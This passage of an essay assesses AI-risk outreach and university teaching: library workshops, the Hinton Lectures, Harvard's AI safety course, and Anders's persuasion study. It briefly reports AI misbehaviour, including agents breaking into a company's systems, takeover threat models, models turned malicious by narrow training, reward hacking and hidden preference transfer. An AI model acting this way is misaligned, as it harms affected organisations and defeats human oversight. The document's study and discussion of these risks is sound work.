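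In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, and so is hardly neutral, but the sums recruiters now receive make the claim plausible.

### A workshop for people with no technical background

*Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026), a June slide deck from AI Safety Awareness Project, begins with the question of what AI is. The presenter compares training a neural network to teaching someone to recognise dogs by showing them lots of pictures. The person learns to do it, but neither teacher nor learner can say quite how. Two AI-generated videos, from 2023 and 2026, then show how fast the technology has improved. The presenter also covers medical benefits and gives a live demonstration of how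 AI could worsen existing problems.

A forecasting exercise runs through the rest of the session. One question is how likely it is that an AI system will copy itself across the internet like a virus before 2030. Participants guess, and then see the collective estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus, which is 80%. The estimates for two other questions are 99% for an AI scamming somebody without being told to, and 30% for unemployment among recent graduates exceeding 20% before 2030. The exercise is much livelier than a lecture, and it makes people commit to a view before they hear someone else's. However, it also teaches them to treat the crowd's estimate as the answer, although the slides include the caveat that such forecasts are "not a crystal ball".

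The presenter then asks participants to imagine starting work at an experimental kindergarten where the children are in full control, and asks whether they could take over from the children. Most adults would presumably say yes. The analogy quickly explains why a superintelligence would not need an army, but it assumes that AI will be as far ahead of adults as adults are of small children, which many sceptics doubt.

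According to one slide, 2,700 researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 14.4% on average. Wilson's own material reports that most respondents to the same survey put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5% or more. Both statements are accurate, because a minority of very high answers raises the average. A presenter can therefore make the same experts sound more or less alarmed by choosing a different summary.

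The AI Safety Awareness Project advertised a 90-minute workshop for several US cities in April 2025 (*AI Safety Workshop Series April 27*, 2025). By January 2026, the group had run more than 50 workshops for over 1,000 library patrons, or about 20 people at a time, according to its training slides for librarians (*AI Safety & Libraries*, 2026). A New York session drew 67 people, according to the group's event page. Chicago Public Library offered separate sessions for older adults.

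Humans in Control runs a shorter event called *AI Reality Check*, a free, plain-language talk about jobs, children and the future, with audience participation and practical ways to act. The group invited people to one at a library in Issaquah, Washington, on a Saturday morning in November 2026, and advertised the same event in New Hampshire as part of a nationwide campaign.

### Discussion groups, book talks and debates

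A local discussion group doesn't need a presenter. Lowcountry Humanists' *Is AI going to kill us all?* (2026) announced a 90-minute evening on 5 November in a library in North Charleston, South Carolina. The hosts, a society of non-religious people who discuss a different topic each month, invited everyone to bring dinner and said there would be no speakers. Their prompt described an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, then noted that some researchers consider extinction warnings speculative or a distraction from present harms. The questions included whether even a small chance of catastrophe justifies extraordinary precautions, whether people neglect the harm AI already does, and what evidence would make participants more or less worried. The last is the best question because no one can answer it just by repeating a position.

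Book talks are the most one-sided format because the author is there to defend a thesis. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 through many public appearances and interviews, including on Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts. MIRI (2025) reports millions of views for them. The book's thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and Soares and Yudkowsky say they mean this literally. MIRI acknowledges that journalists' reactions were often polarised and that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

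Barten's Observatory has organised four debates in which prominent people who worry about extinction, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, faced members of parliament and journalists from outlets such as *Time* and *The Economist*. It held events before the international AI summits, hoping to influence what governments discussed there, and estimates that an event costs about $20,000. But journalists and politicians are not necessarily sceptics, and they may ask hard questions without being able to explain, as a critical AI researcher could, where the technical argument goes wrong.

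### The Hinton Lectures

The AI Safety Foundation organises the Hinton Lectures and invites a different researcher to give them each autumn. Owain Evans gave the 2025 lectures over three evenings. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* reports his team's finding that a little training on a narrow task could make a language model praise dictators and give malicious advice. *The Hinton Lectures* (2025), published by the Global Risk Institute, the founding sponsor, describes a packed theatre.

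Paul Christiano gave the 2026 lectures from 9 to 11 November to audiences at the Metro Toronto Convention Centre and online. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In the transcript Wiblin published, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and the US president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

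The first night covered why AI might try to take over, and on the second Christiano explained why it might succeed. He pointed to a test built from jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. Infobae reports that AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now do around 40%. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asks what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, which he considers similar to mathematics but messier and more dependent on computing power. AI that speeds up AI research could then gain the advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons needed for a takeover.

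Some of the relevant evidence is private. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent weeks at Anthropic looking at internal data and had reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results. A public lecture cannot make that evidence public, so the audience had to take his word for it.

The third night covered remedies, including transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and what slowing down would involve. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until the world has the institutions to slow development further when it matters most. These remedies are mainly jobs for companies and governments.

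### Speakers, sceptics and requests

A famous scientist attracts an audience and can answer difficult questions. But an expert may also have ties that affect how listeners judge the message. Christiano spoke only for himself, but a listener could see his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board as a reason to trust his alarm or to question it. The AI Safety Awareness Project prefers local people. It tells volunteer facilitators that they need no knowledge of AI, because their job is to guide the discussion and let everyone speak. A neighbour may be easier to trust than a stranger from San Francisco, but a facilitator who knows only the slides cannot spot errors in them.

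MIRI has the impression that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem through channels they already trust. For 2026, it planned to produce less new material and to help others reach their own audiences. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 proposal on an online forum, calls for an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British organisation that studies audiences and trains trusted messengers.

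Organisers also have to decide whether to invite a sceptic to speak. Those who believe there is an emergency may see giving a sceptic half the evening as a waste, and the audience may wrongly conclude that experts are evenly split. Without a sceptic, though, the audience can't see whether the case holds up against an informed reply. The Hinton Lectures have so far chosen lecturers who worry about advanced AI. In 2024 Hinton and Jacob Steinhardt, who calls himself a "worried optimist", seemed to agree on stage, and Hinton said only over dinner afterwards that they "agree to disagree", according to Global News' *Why the ‘godfather of AI’ says Industrial Revolution-style job changes loom* (2024). That disagreement would have been worth hearing on stage. The library training slides offer a compromise by preparing staff for common objections, such as that AI is just autocomplete or that people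 can simply turn it off. This is better than ignoring sceptics, but the people answering the objections still choose which ones to include.

Many organisers finish by asking the audience to do something. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal to test campaign messages, explains why: polls find that majorities are concerned, but few people join anything or put pressure on politicians. The June workshop slides end with further courses, career advice and a suggestion that attendees call their senators and representative. MIRI has asked for a bigger commitment, inviting people to sign up for a march on Washington that will go ahead if 100,000 do. In London in early 2026, PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, put the action before the discussion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march, with an estimated 300 people at its peak, followed by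 an assembly where participants discussed their fears in small groups and organisers welcomed respectful disagreement.

Asking the audience to take action at the end of an event gives worried people an outlet. It also makes an educational event political, which is delicate in a public library, and people who came to learn how chatbots work may feel recruited. It seems fairer to tell people beforehand, as Humans in Control does by advertising "practical ways to take action".

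### Whether frightening people is a cost

Christiano told his audience that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his claim implies that most of them have a chance of at least about one in four of dying in an AI accident. That is a terrible thing to tell people, and if it is wrong, he has frightened them for nothing.

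The Observatory's founding statement lists panic, depression and passivity among the harms that others fear from such communication. Its staff had looked at social media responses to existing books and articles about existential risk and had not seen these effects to any significant extent. This is weak evidence, because people who react this way may well not post about it.

The distress is easier to see among people who already think a lot about AI risk. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes an October picnic where a couple of dozen people discussed slowing AI down. Skye Gunasekaran, who thinks better cybersecurity would help a lot, was reconsidering plans for a PhD. Elliot Callender, who wants a complete stop to AI development, had decided to spend the rest of his life trying to prevent AI from killing everyone. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a software job paying nearly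 $200,000 for a safety fellowship at a third of the salary. A recruiter for AI safety would count Khoriaty's decision as a success, but if the danger is much smaller than these people believe, all three are making large sacrifices because of a mistake.

Frightening people can also be counterproductive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that messages about extinction may lead people to stop listening, because they avoid reminders of their own death and struggle with information that has no connection to their lives. In rare cases the reaction may be violent. After a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* noted that the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. One case cannot show how often this happens, but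 organisers who describe an emergency need to be very clear about which responses are unacceptable.

Warnings about AI risk can also raise suspicions about motives. Gizmodo, cited by Infobae, remarked that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps, though it thought it cynical to stop there. MIRI's experience suggests that alarm is not a very reliable way to raise money. Its 2025 appeal told readers that the default outcome of superintelligence is lethal. The appeal raised just over $1.8 million from supporters against a target of $6 million that included matching funds.

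Wilson says the goal is to get people to treat AI safety as a serious priority, not to spread panic. Other organisers say people have a right to know about a danger to their lives, even if it disturbs their peace of mind. Campaigners add that acting makes fear easier to bear. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that a 28-year-old bartender who helped disrupt an industry dinner in London said she wanted to show others they need not feel powerless.

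The right to know is a good reason to give people accurate information, including how uncertain it is, but it does not justify choosing the most frightening version. The case for deliberately raising fear depends on the last premise of the argument, that governments respond to public pressure. If they do, a lower risk of extinction is worth some sleepless nights, but if they do not, the audience loses sleep without any reduction in the risk.

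## The case for university teaching that leaves the conclusion to students

A university class on AI risk can try to help students judge the danger better without telling them how worried to be. Few courses have only this aim, because most people who offer to teach the subject care deeply about it, but several for-credit courses come close.

### Why a teacher might hold back a verdict

Well-informed people disagree widely about AI risk. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works part time on OpenAI's alignment team, started from that disagreement when he advertised a new course. His *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) lists nine predictions people had made for the next decade. In one, AI progress stalls and little changes. In another, a tiny elite captures the wealth, and in the worst, machines take over and up to seven billion people die. Barak got the figures from OpenAI's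 o3 model and called them illustrative.

Barak also gave students a puzzle about expert forecasts. Paul Christiano had once put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and AI reached it in summer 2025. Barak left readers to decide what this meant for Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, by 2030. It could mean that Christiano is too cautious and 15% is too low, or that his forecasts are unreliable and the 15% means little. Students who have thought this through can reason the same way about next year's forecasts, when the professor's own estimate may be out of date.

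Teachers also have power over students. Someone who dislikes a public talk can walk out, but a student needs the grade and may guess that agreeing with the professor is the safest way to get it. The professor then can't tell which students are convinced. This should bother teachers who think the danger from AI is real, because students who agree out of deference can be talked out of that view by someone else who sounds confident.

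The case for leaving the conclusion to students depends on the question being unsettled. A biology teacher who presented evolution as an open question would misinform the class. AI risk is unsettled, because researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction range from almost zero to very high. A teacher can leave the size of the risk open and still point out that even a 5% chance of extinction would be a terrible danger.

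Recruiters might reply that students need direction more than balance. A commenter on Barak's online *Call for suggestions* for the course predicted that many students would suddenly realise that artificial general intelligence (AGI) affected their life plans, and urged him to have career advice ready. That seems right, since it is unkind to frighten students and then offer them no guidance. Teachers can advise the students who ask without building the course around career advice.

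### Barak's course at Harvard

Barak's course, CS 2881R, met for almost three hours every Thursday in autumn 2025. Students were expected to be proficient with proofs, probability and the basics of machine learning (Harvard's *CS 2881R*, 2025). Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course, around half of them experienced undergraduates.

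Applicants had to do "homework zero", which meant reproducing a version of the result from Owain Evans's Hinton Lectures that narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly. Barak offered them up to $40 each for computing costs. For the midterm assignment, students reproduced one of five safety papers and made a small change, such as trying the method on a different model.

Having students rerun experiments is a very good way to teach them to judge claims about AI risk. A student who has rerun an experiment in which a model misbehaved knows how easily the effect appears and what makes it go away, while a lecturer can only report that it happened. Rinberg came to think that many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that universities could be useful by checking when such results fail to hold. Students trained this way learn to doubt the claims of safety researchers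 as well as those of AI companies.

Before each class, students read papers on Perusall, a website where they could comment on the text and reply to each other. Barak used the comments to find out what confused the students. His *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written partway through the term, describes a session in which groups drafted their own rules for how an AI model should behave. The discussion fascinated him, and he thought some of it might influence his work on OpenAI's rules. It also overran, so he had to postpone that week's student experiment.

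Nearly every week, about four volunteers presented a small experiment related to the lecture, for no credit. Barak wanted them to present failures too, because researchers usually hear only about the finished product. For the final project, students wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster, with roughly $500 per project available for expenses. Two of the roughly 23 projects were on how to identify an unknown model from its answers to a few questions. One group whose work appears on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) studied how one model can pick up another's hidden preferences, such as a liking for owls, from lists of numbers.

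Guest speakers gave many of the lectures. They came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and from economics. Barak acknowledged a potential conflict of interest. He was trying to include other perspectives, but he could get speakers from OpenAI more easily and knew OpenAI's methods best. He wrote that he was not sure how well he was handling this and that the students would eventually tell him.

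Readers of Rinberg's account disagreed about how much the connection to OpenAI mattered. One worried that courses so close to OpenAI would dismiss the danger of AI systems that improve themselves, which OpenAI has said it wants to develop. Another thought the connection acceptable if the instructor made clear that many reasonable people consider the AI companies' work highly irresponsible. This second reader was more concerned that people who are very worried about AI rarely get the chance to teach such courses.

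Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026. Barak (2026) lists guest lectures by the AI researcher John Schulman on reward hacking (models getting high scores by cheating) and by Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones on the economics of AI.

### What the Harvard students thought

The students liked the course. In the official evaluation by Harvard (2025), they gave it an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department. Of the 65 students, 44 responded to the evaluation and only 35 answered that question, so the average represents just over half the class. The main weakness was feedback on their work, which they rated 3.59, slightly below the department's average. Several also complained that the staff announced projects late.

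One student made a much more serious complaint, that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student thought much of this work was speculative and full of problems, and wanted the whole class to argue about it and question the guests. That was difficult because people sat at group tables and could not easily see each other. Barak also put recordings of almost every meeting on YouTube, which the student called "one way to make sure discussions will never become too controversial".

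The same wording appears under several questions, so a single student probably wrote all of it. Others disagreed. Of the 31 who answered, 29 agreed that most students listened with an open mind, and 27 of 29 felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. That is reassuring, but people can also feel comfortable in a class where nobody challenges the speaker. The teaching staff's anonymous survey, which 21 of 69 students answered, partly supports the complaint. Rinberg, who used ChatGPT to summarise the responses, reported a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to question speakers, and said a few students thought recording had discouraged candour.

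Recording the lectures is valuable because anyone in the world can watch them, but Barak could keep most of that benefit by switching off the camera when discussion starts. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, a similar seminar, debates about papers count for 35% of the grade, and two panels are scheduled almost every week. Students there have to argue in front of each other even if none of them would volunteer to.

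The Harvard students' views moved in different directions. One "learned not to fear the rapid growth of AI" and left cautiously optimistic. Another now considered AI safety the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it. A third took some risks of misalignment more seriously but still saw AI as a normal technology for the near future, with harms such as scams and job losses. This is roughly the spread one would hope for from a course without a set conclusion, though the students probably disagreed beforehand too. A fourth had never believed in a short-term AI takeover and was pleased to find that Barak held a similar view. That is less encouraging, since a professor's agreement is weak support for a view.

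Whether the course did the less frightened student good depends on whether the earlier fear was excessive, and nobody measured that.

The course also influenced students' career plans, although recruiting was not its stated aim. Of 32 students who answered, 18 said it had influenced their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much". Harvard did not ask in which direction, and many were already interested. Jay, one of the students who gave their reasons for enrolling in *cs 2881r ai safety week 1 introduction*, already helped run Harvard's AI safety student group. Homework zero would have put off most people with only a mild interest. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the main funder of recruitment, commented under Rinberg's account that the organisation would like more universities to run the seminar and might help with costs, so a funder can evidently see such a course as a source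 of recruits even if its teacher does not.

Course evaluations mostly measure whether students enjoyed a course and felt that they learned something, not whether they became better at judging AI risk, which is the aim of this kind of teaching. Harvard had no answers from the start of term to compare with, and no comparison group of similar students who took something else. Teachers could fairly easily give students an unfamiliar safety paper in the first week and another in the last, and have someone who doesn't know which week each answer came from mark how well students spotted the flaws. They could also score students' forecasts a year later, or look at what students do, as researchers did in a randomised study of ethics teaching and meat purchases.

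### Broader courses in Chicago and Austin

AI also affects students who cannot program or follow proofs. At the University of Chicago, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist and computational scientist James Evans teach a course called "Are We Doomed?". Rivka Galchen attended it in 2024 for *The New Yorker*. Each week, several dozen undergraduates and graduate students met for about three hours to hear an expert on a threat to civilisation, such as nuclear war, climate change, engineered disease or AI, and then ask questions.

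The reading list included a report by the UN's climate panel, chapters of Toby Ord's existential-risk book *The Precipice*, a novel by Ursula K. Le Guin, and the films *Dr. Strangelove* and *Wall-E*. Before the AI session, students read about AI-designed bioweapons, surveillance and machines that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Geoffrey Hinton then told them by video that he expected things to go terribly wrong, and soon. The students laughed when he answered a question about safeguards with "My advice is to be seventy-six", his age at the time. He recommended plumbing to someone who asked which careers AI would eliminate.

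The variety has advantages. A student who has spent a week on nuclear war can ask how the evidence for AI extinction compares, and a comic film about the end of the world prompts a different kind of thought from a technical report. But every week covers another possible catastrophe, and a single session with a famous pessimist leaves little time to hear from anyone who disagrees with him. A student could reasonably take the syllabus as an answer to the question in the course's title.

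The University of Texas at Austin instead treats extinction as a small part of a general course on AI. It first offered the one-credit online course, which has no prerequisites, in autumn 2023. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 788 people signed up, including 132 undergraduates taking it for credit and hundreds of staff and faculty members. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave one of the 14 lectures, on alignment and existential threats.

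At the end of the course, about 150 participants rated their abilities on a five-point scale, both as they were then and, from memory, as they had been before the course. Their ratings rose by 1.19 points for evaluating news stories about AI and by 1.03 for telling AI science from science fiction. These are large gains in confidence, but nobody tested whether participants had become better at either task. The survey also counted towards the undergraduates' grades, and the live audience had fallen from 387 in the first week to 170 in later ones.

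The university expanded the course to three credits in autumn 2024. Xu, Procko and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* that the guest lectures had not fitted together well. In the new version, students watched the lectures in advance, annotated easier readings and wrote short essays applying ethical theories to cases such as AI surveillance. One instructor then led a weekly live session, using slides with students' comments to set out different views. For the final project, students chose an AI tool that interested them and assessed one of its risks in depth, drawing on at least six sources. In total, 206 students finished the course and 7 withdrew.

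The course covered alignment and existential threats in the thirteenth of its 14 weeks. By then students had built a simple image classifier and tested language models for false answers, so they were much better able to judge a claim about superintelligence than people hearing it at a one-off talk. But one week is short for a danger that some experts consider the most important of all, and giving it the same time as computer vision implies that it is no more important.

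AI risk sometimes gets only one class in a course. The professor of an AI ethics course invited Aryeh Englander to teach a two-hour class on "AI apocalypse" scenarios, after earlier classes on topics such as privacy, bias and autonomous weapons. Englander asked an online forum for materials, and one person recommended the reading guides from AGI Safety Fundamentals, the Cambridge course built around the arguments for concern. A busy guest lecturer who borrows the best available materials can therefore give a one-sided class without meaning to.

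### Geoff Anders's persuasion experiment

*AGI threat persuasion study* (Anders, 2011) describes a deliberately one-sided approach to teaching. Geoff Anders, of Leverage Research, spent three sessions in each of two undergraduate classes trying to make students believe that AGI would soon cause human extinction. He used what he called "rational and non-rational methods of persuasion", and surveyed the students before and after.

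The classes were supposed to teach students to construct and assess arguments. Anders had already mentioned a couple of times that the AI arguments were "awesome" or "epic". He picked "freaky" material where he could, including a video of a walking robot called BigDog, but did not comment on how unsettling it was. He also played two clips from *Terminator 2*, one of a war between humans and robots and the other with the most ominous dialogue he could find. Throughout the discussions he did his best to appear neutral and hide his own views.

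In the cleverest exercise, Anders asked students how an AI would become the best possible chess player. When they suggested that it would study the rules and calculate moves, he pointed out that a thunderstorm could cut off its power, so it would need a backup generator. People might not want to install one, which Anders called "the human compliance problem". By working through such problems, students saw for themselves why a machine with a harmless goal might try to control people, and at least a few came to imagine AIs far more creative and powerful than the ones in the film.

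Afterwards, the students said they now expected AGI to have a larger and worse impact than they had thought before. The shift was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would not easily explain it.

Readers examined the study closely in an online discussion, *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, and one found a mistake in the data. Three students in the 8:30 class had answered only the second survey, but a table recorded their answers as changes, so an answer of 4 would count as a rise of 4. This distorted the averages for that class and for both classes together. Anders corrected the mistake and credited the reader. When the reader noticed it again in the next version, Anders fixed it again. The final conclusions did not change, because they rested on a comparison that excluded anyone who had answered only one survey.

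The lack of a comparison group was harder to fix. One critic suspected that a competent professor could make students more afraid of any threat they had heard of, as long as the professor believed in it. The critic wanted other classes to be taught nothing about AI, or to be taught that the biblical End Times were near, and liked another reader's suggestion of an alien invasion even better. Anders thought his "before" survey already covered the first case but found the idea of an alternative threat interesting. It is a very good idea, because if students became just as afraid of aliens, the shift in their views on AI would mostly reflect the professor's influence rather than the quality of the argument.

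Critics also objected that Anders gave students no homework and no time outside class to find counterarguments, and did not invite or quote an expert who disagreed. They found a large gap in his argument, too. He reasoned that almost any goal would be catastrophic if a powerful enough AI pursued it, so building an AGI with almost any goal would be a catastrophe. One reader replied that almost any string of characters is gibberish, but most books aren't, because writers don't choose letters at random. Anders's conclusion follows only if good goals are very hard to build into a machine and a first attempt will probably fail. Many people believe this, but it is the part that needs defending. Finding that gap would have been an excellent assignment for a class on assessing arguments.

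Anders replied that he was testing a method of persuasion, not what students would do with an unbiased presentation of the evidence. He promised to make this clearer, and the later summary mentions non-rational methods. His reply is a fair answer to critics who thought he had run a biased study of whether AI is dangerous, but it does not justify treating students this way in a course meant to teach them to reason.

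### Where teaching ends and persuasion begins

Teaching that leaves the conclusion to students can use the same techniques as teaching that steers them to one. Chicago's students also watched films about the end of the world, and teachers have used leading questions since Socrates. One reader who accused Anders of using "dark arts" still thought it excellent that he kept asking how the AI would achieve its goals. The difference is partly that students can discuss *Dr. Strangelove* as a film with a point of view, whereas Anders chose his clips for the mood they would create.

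One test of a teaching method is whether it would work just as well for a false claim. Ominous dialogue, advance hype and a professor's air of neutrality could make students fear a threat that isn't real, such as an alien invasion. Homework zero couldn't do this because it relies on an experiment, which can fail. If a safety result were wrong, Barak's students would have a decent chance of finding out, whatever he believed. Debates and good counterarguments offer less protection, since a skilled debater can win with a bad case.

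A teacher should also be able to tell students what a lesson is for without undermining it. Barak can tell his class that he works for OpenAI, and students can then take that into account. Anders could not have kept appearing neutral if he had announced that he wanted to convince everyone they were going to die. Students find it harder to challenge a strong view when the teacher hides it, so a professor worried about AI would do better to state the view and give high marks to students who argue against it well.

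A teacher can bias a course without meaning to, though. Barak did not set out to make his students trust the industry, but his contacts shaped the guest list, and at least one student thought the result was far too respectful. Stanford (2024) says that its introductory AI safety course prepares students to "critically assess and contribute to safe AI development". Both aims are worthwhile, but people who hope to contribute to a field have a reason to judge it leniently.

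Presenting both sides can also move students away from the teacher's view. In the first survey in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which included counterarguments, readers were much more likely to lower their estimate of the danger than to raise it. A teacher who is worried about AI risk and tempted to omit the counterarguments would do better to check whether they are good, keep the ones that are, and show students the replies.

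## The case that awareness-raising does little or does harm

Critics of awareness-raising make three objections: that a lack of information isn't what stops people from acting, that attention to powerful AI speeds up its development, and that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing. The first could apply to almost any event, the second depends on who is in the audience, and the third depends on what the speaker says. The stakes also differ, because a lecture that brings money into AI development could increase the danger it warns about, while one that nobody acts on only wastes an evening.

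### Whether information is what people lack

In the 1980s, researchers began to use the term "information deficit model" for the widely held belief that the public is sceptical of science and new technology largely because it knows too little about them, and that explaining the facts will persuade it. This assumption is easy to make without noticing, as Noah Wilson did when he concluded from his pilot study that people who doubt AI risk mostly fail to understand it.

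The model fell out of favour because giving people more information often doesn't change what they believe or do. People also judge new facts partly by whether they fit their political and cultural values, so publicity can harden a disagreement. Ann Christiano and Annie Neimand, of the University of Florida, argued against awareness campaigns in a 2017 essay, *Stop Raising Awareness Already*, which appears in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Essentials of Social Innovation*. They describe four ways a campaign can fail: people may not act, the message may reach the wrong audience, it may do harm, or it may provoke a backlash.

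Christiano and Neimand's example of awareness-raising that leads to inaction is a 2011 blog post by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It explained how to prepare for a zombie apocalypse as a way of teaching people to prepare for real disasters such as earthquakes and floods. So many people tried to read it that the website crashed within minutes. But when the communication researcher Julia Fraustino tested similar messages, people who saw funny ones were less likely to prepare for a disaster than people who saw serious ones. Christiano and Neimand's example of reaching the wrong audience is a set of labels meant to steer shoppers away from overfished seafood, which influenced only people who already belonged to environmental organisations. AI risk events can easily have this problem too. In 2013, most of the people at MIRI's public events were close friends.

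The evidence for harm and backlash is weaker. Christiano and Neimand suggest that *Dumb Ways to Die*, a cheerful Australian cartoon about railway safety, may have made death look appealing to people at risk of suicide, but they offer no evidence that it did. They also blame a high-profile lobbying campaign for low uptake of the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer. They say that only 33% of girls and 7% of boys received it in the years that followed, compared with 90% of children before the controversy. The 90% figure cannot be right for the HPV vaccine, because US regulators had approved it only in the year of the controversy. The figure probably belongs to the hepatitis B vaccine, which doctors had introduced quietly. The comparison would still favour the quiet approach, but comparing two different vaccines is much less convincing than comparing uptake of one vaccine before and after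 a campaign.

Christiano and Neimand themselves accept the best reply to their essay, which is that raising awareness of something unknown can help as part of a larger effort. They credit the Occupy movement with drawing national attention to income inequality. That reply applied well to AI risk in 2014, when few people had heard of it, but less well now that most American voters tell pollsters AI might threaten humanity's survival.

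They also describe awareness campaigns that worked because the organisers knew whom they needed to persuade. In 2014 the makers of the climate documentary *Chasing Ice* held 90 screenings and discussions across Ohio to change the mind of one congressman, Pat Tiberi, who openly denied climate change. They worked through his constituents, churches and farmers, and he eventually changed his position. The tour had no comparison group. 80,000 Hours recommends a similar approach for AI, in which constituents press an undecided politician.

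Christiano and Neimand also want every campaign to ask for something specific, as Denver's water utility did when it asked residents to water for two minutes less. Organisers of AI risk events struggle to find an equivalent. A frightened listener can phone a politician, which takes ten minutes but feels too small to matter, or spend years changing careers.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) partly blame the message. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people underestimate exponential growth. By contrast, public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, which is a reason to change the subject of a talk rather than cancel it.

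The objection does not apply to teaching that aims only to impart knowledge. Christiano and Neimand themselves say that an awareness campaign can work for that purpose. Boaz Barak's students at Harvard wanted to understand AI safety research, and the course could succeed even if none of them acted on what they learned.

### The proposal to copy career clubs

Critics of campus discussion groups say students lack skills and a good reason to attend. One organiser, who had run marketing for Columbia University's effective altruism group, put up attractive posters inviting students to scan a code and talk about AI. People applied, but the talented machine learning students did not. The organiser concluded that ambitious students would rather build their careers than have philosophical discussions.

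The organiser therefore proposed that AI safety groups copy Machine Learning at Berkeley, a student club whose members, about 50 in total, spend 15 hours a week on courses and projects, some of which become published papers. Neither the members nor the people who run the club are paid, yet it accepts only about 7% of applicants. Students want to join because the work helps them get jobs and because the other members are good. At the University of Southern California, organisers tried something similar with a course that introduced existential risk but consisted largely of technical projects. In its first semester, it attracted 30 students, all with strong backgrounds in machine learning.

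That result shows that the course attracted skilled students, which is encouraging, but not that any of them went on to work on safety. An organiser from Oxford, where a similar research programme was running, said the group there made students take an introductory safety course first. Machine learning students are so keen to do research, the organiser explained, that a club offering projects straight away could end up mostly training people whose main interest is making AI more powerful. The person who wrote the proposal suggested requiring technical training before the research, so that organisers could see who cared about safety. The same person thought that dinners with researchers and constant talk about safety might account for most of the change in attitudes.

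There is good evidence that interest in AI safety is no longer scarce. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told the publication that academia "is not hurting for students". She also compared people's suspicion of AI safety recruiters to what they feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

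80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact have claimed to be short only of exceptional applicants. If so, another poster or introductory talk will mostly bring in more applicants who aren't exceptional. Technical projects would at least show organisers which students are good, though student clubs may not be the right place for them. A commenter on *Many university community builders are considering pivoting their groups* had this doubt, because clubs spend so much of their time on things other than developing skills, and suggested leaving this work to specialised programmes like the one in Cambridge.

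The career-club proposal therefore applies only to students who might become technical researchers. Even for them, its author did not want to abolish discussion, and thought it might suit those who will do conceptual work. A law student who will never train a neural network needs something else, as do the managers and founders that people in the field now say it lacks. Because student groups seem to change careers so little, it would be worth running both kinds of group and comparing them.

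### How a talk helped to fund DeepMind

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit on how neuroscience could help people build artificial general intelligence. The logo of his new company, DeepMind, appeared in the corner of his first slide. Nobody had mentioned the company in public before. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation and that the lecture was "an alibi", because he really needed a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference.

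DeepMind went on to raise £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel, and Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014. DT Next reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and that Hassabis now oversees Google's AI efforts. If so, one of the first people to warn about powerful AI helped start one of the companies now racing to build it.

The investment is not in doubt, but the account of Hassabis's motives is second-hand because he declined to be interviewed. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously.

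But no warning persuaded either man to build AI. Hassabis already wanted to, and Thiel had told the 2009 Summit that he worried more about the singularity taking too long to arrive than about a robot uprising. The Summit also wasn't only about danger, and the 2010 talks included "AI against Aging". The practical lesson is that a meeting for people who take powerful AI seriously will attract some who are keen to build it and some who can pay for it, and the organisers cannot control what they say to each other between talks.

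### Fear of AI in the founding of OpenAI

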